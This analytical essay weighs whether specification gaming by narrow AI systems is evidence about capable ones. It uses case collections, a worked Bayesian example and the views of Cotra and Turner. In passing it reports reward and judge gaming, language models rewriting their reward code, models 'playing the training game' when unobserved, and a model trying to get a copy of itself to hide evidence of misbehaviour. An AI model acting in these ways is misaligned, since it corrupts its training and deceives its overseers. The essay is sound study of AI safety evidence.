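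Dharna and colleagues include a case from a tokamak, a reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Researchers trained a network to control the magnetic coils, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did so with coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because it might break the reactor, so the team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it. The network was narrow and had no information about mechanical strain, much as the boat had none about racing. The case therefore extends the proof to expensive physical equipment with experts present, but not to more capable learners.

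*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) claims no more than such a proof can support. It says there is strong evidence that AI systems will game their specifications "to some degree". It adds that most of the clear examples came from toy environments and that none had been catastrophic, so there was no direct evidence of harm on that scale.

### Why the collections give no rate

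The objection is right about the second use because a list of examples can't show how common gaming is, though this has little to do with weak learners. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls gaming "extremely common" among AI systems and refers the reader to a list of around 70 examples. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it "very common" and also cites collected examples. Calculating a rate also requires the number of systems that could have gamed but did not. Seventy cases among a thousand systems would be 7 percent, while seventy among a million would be 0.007 percent.

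Nobody collected that second number. The compiler of the public list took cases from earlier lists and a submission form, and wanted behaviours that were "clearly hacks", not just poor solutions. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, which they call "greatest hits". Dharna and colleagues posted their call on social media and also approached researchers who had told them such stories before. They asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe".

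That call also said that such stories "teach us how the unexpected is routine". The finished collection of 26 anecdotes concludes that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". That may be true, but a collection of only surprising cases would look much the same if such cases were rare.

The lists also leave out many cases of gaming. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the bug and rerun the experiment, and that stories about being surprised don't fit well in scientific papers. Of the 26 anecdotes in the later collection, 16 were newly documented, so until then they had mostly circulated by word of mouth.

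These two distortions work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is. Suppose researchers carry out 10,000 training runs. A collector would receive 50 stories if 1 percent of the runs involved gaming and researchers reported half of those, or if 50 percent involved gaming and they reported one in a hundred. So a sceptic can't use the lists to argue that gaming is rare, either. Estimating a rate requires a study that also records the runs without gaming, as the recent benchmarks with planted shortcuts do, and even then the rate applies only to tasks like the ones in the study.

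### A cause that different learners share

In the third use, the case illustrates an argument that has other support. The argument might be that training strengthens whatever earns reward, which follows from how the updates work and does not depend on the boat example. The boat then shows what the process looks like in practice. Turner's complaint about the boat implies that this use requires the weak system and the strong one to share the cause. Giving two behaviours the same name does not show that they do.

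Dharna and colleagues argue that similar exploits recur because they share a cause. Sims's evolved creatures grew tall and fell over, and reinforcement learning later produced closely related tricks with body shape in a two-dimensional simulator. MAP-Elites, a search method that keeps an archive of varied solutions, found a way for a six-legged robot to move upside down without using its feet. A simulated humanoid trained by reinforcement learning travelled on its hips. Dharna and colleagues conclude that gaming is not specific to one kind of optimizer, which seems correct. But all of these learners were narrow, so weakness could still be the cause.

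Two of their other cases go a little further, because they involve language models. Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model judged the answers, and the search favoured prompts whose answers the judge most confidently called unsafe. Some of the winning prompts were so strange that the judge began to call safe answers unsafe, and the archive of saved prompts filled with ones that did not work. A judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time was harder to fool.

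In the other case, a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model steered every story it was given to continue towards a wedding party, in one instance by ending the story and starting a new one about a wedding. Paul Christiano, who worked on the project, suggested that the reward model was a weak judge of sentiment and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

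The GPT model had learned from a vast amount of text and the claw's controller from almost nothing, yet training led both to behavior that a learned judge scored too highly. This supports a shared cause for one kind of gaming, in which a system exploits a judge's errors. It doesn't show whether a model that understood its task would have refrained from exploiting those errors, because training adjusted the GPT model to raise its score regardless of what it understood.

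A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* attributed the boat's behavior mainly to online learning, in which an agent learns from its own fresh trials. Offline learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings, is said to be surprisingly robust to a badly chosen reward. If that is right, the boat illustrates a danger of trial and error more than a danger of flawed objectives, and capable systems could avoid it by learning offline. Another commenter replied that offline learners are robust because they stay close to what the recordings contain, whereas people want AI that can do new things. Online learning and a flawed reward are compatible explanations, since trial and error let the boat find the lagoon and the points kept it there.

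Turner's condition is hardest to meet for an AI that adopts reward as its goal. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, language models trained on minor gaming occasionally went on to rewrite their reward code, which partly links ordinary gaming to such an AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accordingly classes this result as a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The link is weak because the rewriting was rare. It also connects one language model behaviour to another, so it doesn't make the boat example better evidence.

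### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how little a classical case can settle and what would settle more. Let hypothesis A be that gaming follows from flawed objectives, and hypothesis B that it is a symptom of incompetence. The rule for updating is

new odds of A to B = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true).

All the probabilities here are invented. Suppose a classical case has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B, because an incompetent learner with a flawed reward would probably game it on either view. Even odds then become 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to 1, which is 53 percent for A. Now suppose a system games a task even though it can state the intended goal, and that this has a probability of 0.7 under A and 0.1 under B. This second observation multiplies the odds by 7, bringing them to about 7.9 to 1, or 89 percent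 for A.

Readers who assign other probabilities get other results.

| Reader's view | Classical case (A / B) | Gaming despite knowing the goal (A / B) | Belief in A after the first | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 53% | 89% |
| Much recent gaming is honest confusion about the rules | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 53% | 61% |
| Classical cases fit incompetence better | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 40% | 82% |
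| Neither kind of case distinguishes A from B | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 50% | 50% |

The second row is a reasonable position for a sceptic, because in several of the recent studies it was unclear whether the model had broken a rule or misread one, and a competent but confused system could also game the specification if B were true. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the first row's numbers, a reader who begins at 20 percent for A reaches 66 percent instead of 89.

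Repeating the first update for every entry on a list would be a mistake. Sixty classical cases, each multiplying the odds by 1.125, would raise even odds to a probability of 99.9 percent, but this calculation treats the cases as independent and ignores how they reached the list. Collectors who search widely will find some examples under either hypothesis. If only one project in a thousand produced a striking exploit, the chance of at least one among 10,000 projects would still be above 99.99 percent. The same caution applies to a single widely shared, alarming story about a new model.

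Neither A nor B explains all the evidence, either. In the experiments that made learners stronger, practice removed the phantom crafting table in Minecraft, as B predicts, but larger networks gamed the reward more in the highway-merging task, as A predicts. The percentages are best read as estimates of how likely each explanation is to apply to the next flawed reward.

### Whether good behaviour by weak systems counts

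If gaming by weak systems is uninformative, their good behaviour is uninformative too. Suppose a weak learner like the boat has the same probability of gaming under A and under B, say 0.8. Its probability of not gaming is then 0.2 under both, so the odds between A and B stay the same whether the boat circles or races.

The symmetry is exact only when the two probabilities are equal. With the original 0.9 and 0.8, a weak learner would leave a flawed reward unexploited with probability 0.1 under A and 0.2 under B, so seeing this would lower the probability of A from 50 to 33 percent. This shift is larger than the one the boat produced because the result is less expected. A sceptic who concedes that weak systems provide a little evidence could therefore give more weight to their good behaviour than to their gaming, provided they were capable of finding and using the exploit.

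A sceptic might also defend a one-sided rule by comparing behaviour with skill. If a weak chess program can beat a grandmaster, a stronger one surely can too, but a weak program's defeat is little evidence of how a stronger one would do. By analogy, good behaviour in a weak system would be evidence that strong ones will behave well, but gaming by a weak system would not be evidence about strong ones.

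The analogy fails when a weak system behaves well because it lacks skill. The weaker NetHack agent, for example, never used the hallucination exploit because it could not survive long enough to reach it. It is reassuring when a system doesn't use an exploit it could have used, but weak systems often lack the ability to use one.

People who worry about AI takeover sometimes discount evidence from weak systems, as the sceptic does. Ajeya Cotra does so in Cold Takes' *Appendices*, the notes to a 2022 essay on how the easiest route to very powerful AI could end in a takeover. She worries about models that "play the training game", behaving as their supervisors want when they might be caught and otherwise doing whatever earns more reward. She wrote that the models of the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness for this, so it was hard to describe a realistic experiment on them that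 would change her beliefs much. The experiments researchers had cited to her had left her "fairly unmoved".

Cotra compares the situation to one in which aliens, less technologically advanced than humans, learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years. They want to know whether the humans will conquer them, but they can experiment only on mice that an earlier ship dropped off. Cotra thinks they would do better to reason from what they already believe than to extrapolate from the mice. She calls the comparison deliberately too extreme, and has more hope for experiments on small AI models, partly because these have a more human mix of abilities than mice do, including the ability to talk.

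The aliens could still learn some things about humans from mice, such as which gases humans breathe and which poisons harm them, because mice and humans share the relevant biology. But they could not learn about human weapons or treaties this way. Similarly, experiments on weak models are informative about how training changes a network, but much less informative about plans that only a strong model could make.

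Cotra relies on this division when she answers researchers who say that gradient descent tends to work better than theory predicts. For example, very large networks were expected to memorise their training data and fail on anything new, but they often do well on new data. Some researchers take such results as a reason to expect that experiments will also find a way to train docile, well-meaning models. Cotra replies that the results show gradient descent is good at finding models that earn high reward, which may not be the models people hope for. Her reply uses evidence from the same present-day networks whose behaviour she otherwise discounts. This is consistent if she treats those networks as evidence about training and discounts their behaviour only as evidence about strategy.

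Her reason for the discount has also weakened since 2022. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2024 test in which Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings among documents on programming and start-ups and asked Claude 3 Opus to find it. The model found it and added that someone might have inserted it to test whether the model was paying attention. Dharna and colleagues call this a weak form of meta-cognition, because the model answered the question and also commented that the test was artificial. They note that this doesn't show exploitation. More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get a copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If experiments are informative only when models have situational awareness, experiments on current models deserve more weight than those available to Cotra.

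A discount of this kind can also protect a belief from any evidence. The commenter who blamed the boat's behaviour on online learning complained that when some people are told existing algorithms do not seem dangerous, they answer that future ones will be different. The commenter called this "an unlimited excuse to never update", and added that the core of reinforcement learning had changed little in over three decades. Someone else replied that assuming the future will resemble the past has a great track record, but that the future has never been exactly like the past, and that predicting the difference is the whole task. The complaint applies equally to a sceptic who dismisses each new case of gaming because the next model will be smarter.

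The sceptic can accept this symmetry and still conclude that the classical cases should not change anyone's estimate. But the sceptic can then no longer draw reassurance from other narrow systems. AlphaGo Zero's clean record at Go is no more evidence about a capable general system than the boat's behaviour is, so the optimistic conclusion needs evidence from capable systems.

### What each side said would change its mind

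Cotra mainly said that her view would shift if an argument exposed a flaw in her reasoning. She also described a kind of experiment that would shift it a lot if researchers could repeat it many times in different domains.

1. Show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red.
2. Describe a training procedure that should favour using that ability, such as rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object.
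3. Predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approaching purple objects.
4. Train the model and show that the prediction was right.

She reasons that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a specific way in which gradient descent falls short of the highest reward. Correctly predicting such shortfalls would show that somebody has that knowledge. She expected most people, including optimists, to think this would be very hard to do.

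Researchers could adapt her procedure to gaming. They would confirm that a model can carry out an exploit and can state the purpose of the task, predict that it will do the intended task anyway, and then train it on a reward that favours the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao trained models on a flawed reward in this way, but without telling them the purpose. A sceptic could fairly object that requiring a prediction asks for too much. If a hundred models in varied tasks didn't use an exploit that would have raised their reward, that would be reassuring even if nobody had predicted exactly what they would do instead.

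In his essay, Turner, who is on the other side of the debate, supports testing models for scheming and considers it reasonable to adopt rules of the form "if we observe autonomous power-seeking, then we take specific countermeasures". He limits his optimism to models that learn mainly from human text and are then lightly trained on human feedback. When a commenter asked about training powerful systems for a very long time on the outcomes of their actions, Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency may well produce it, but he did not think it obvious that disaster would follow. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, which brings practice closer to the case he excluded, though he did not say how much training counts as light.

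Neither text gives a rate of gaming that would count against its author's view, so both sides can cite the same result as support. For example, a general warning roughly halved gaming for most agents in the benchmark by Roth and colleagues. A sceptic could cite the drop, while someone worried about capable systems could cite the gaming that remained.
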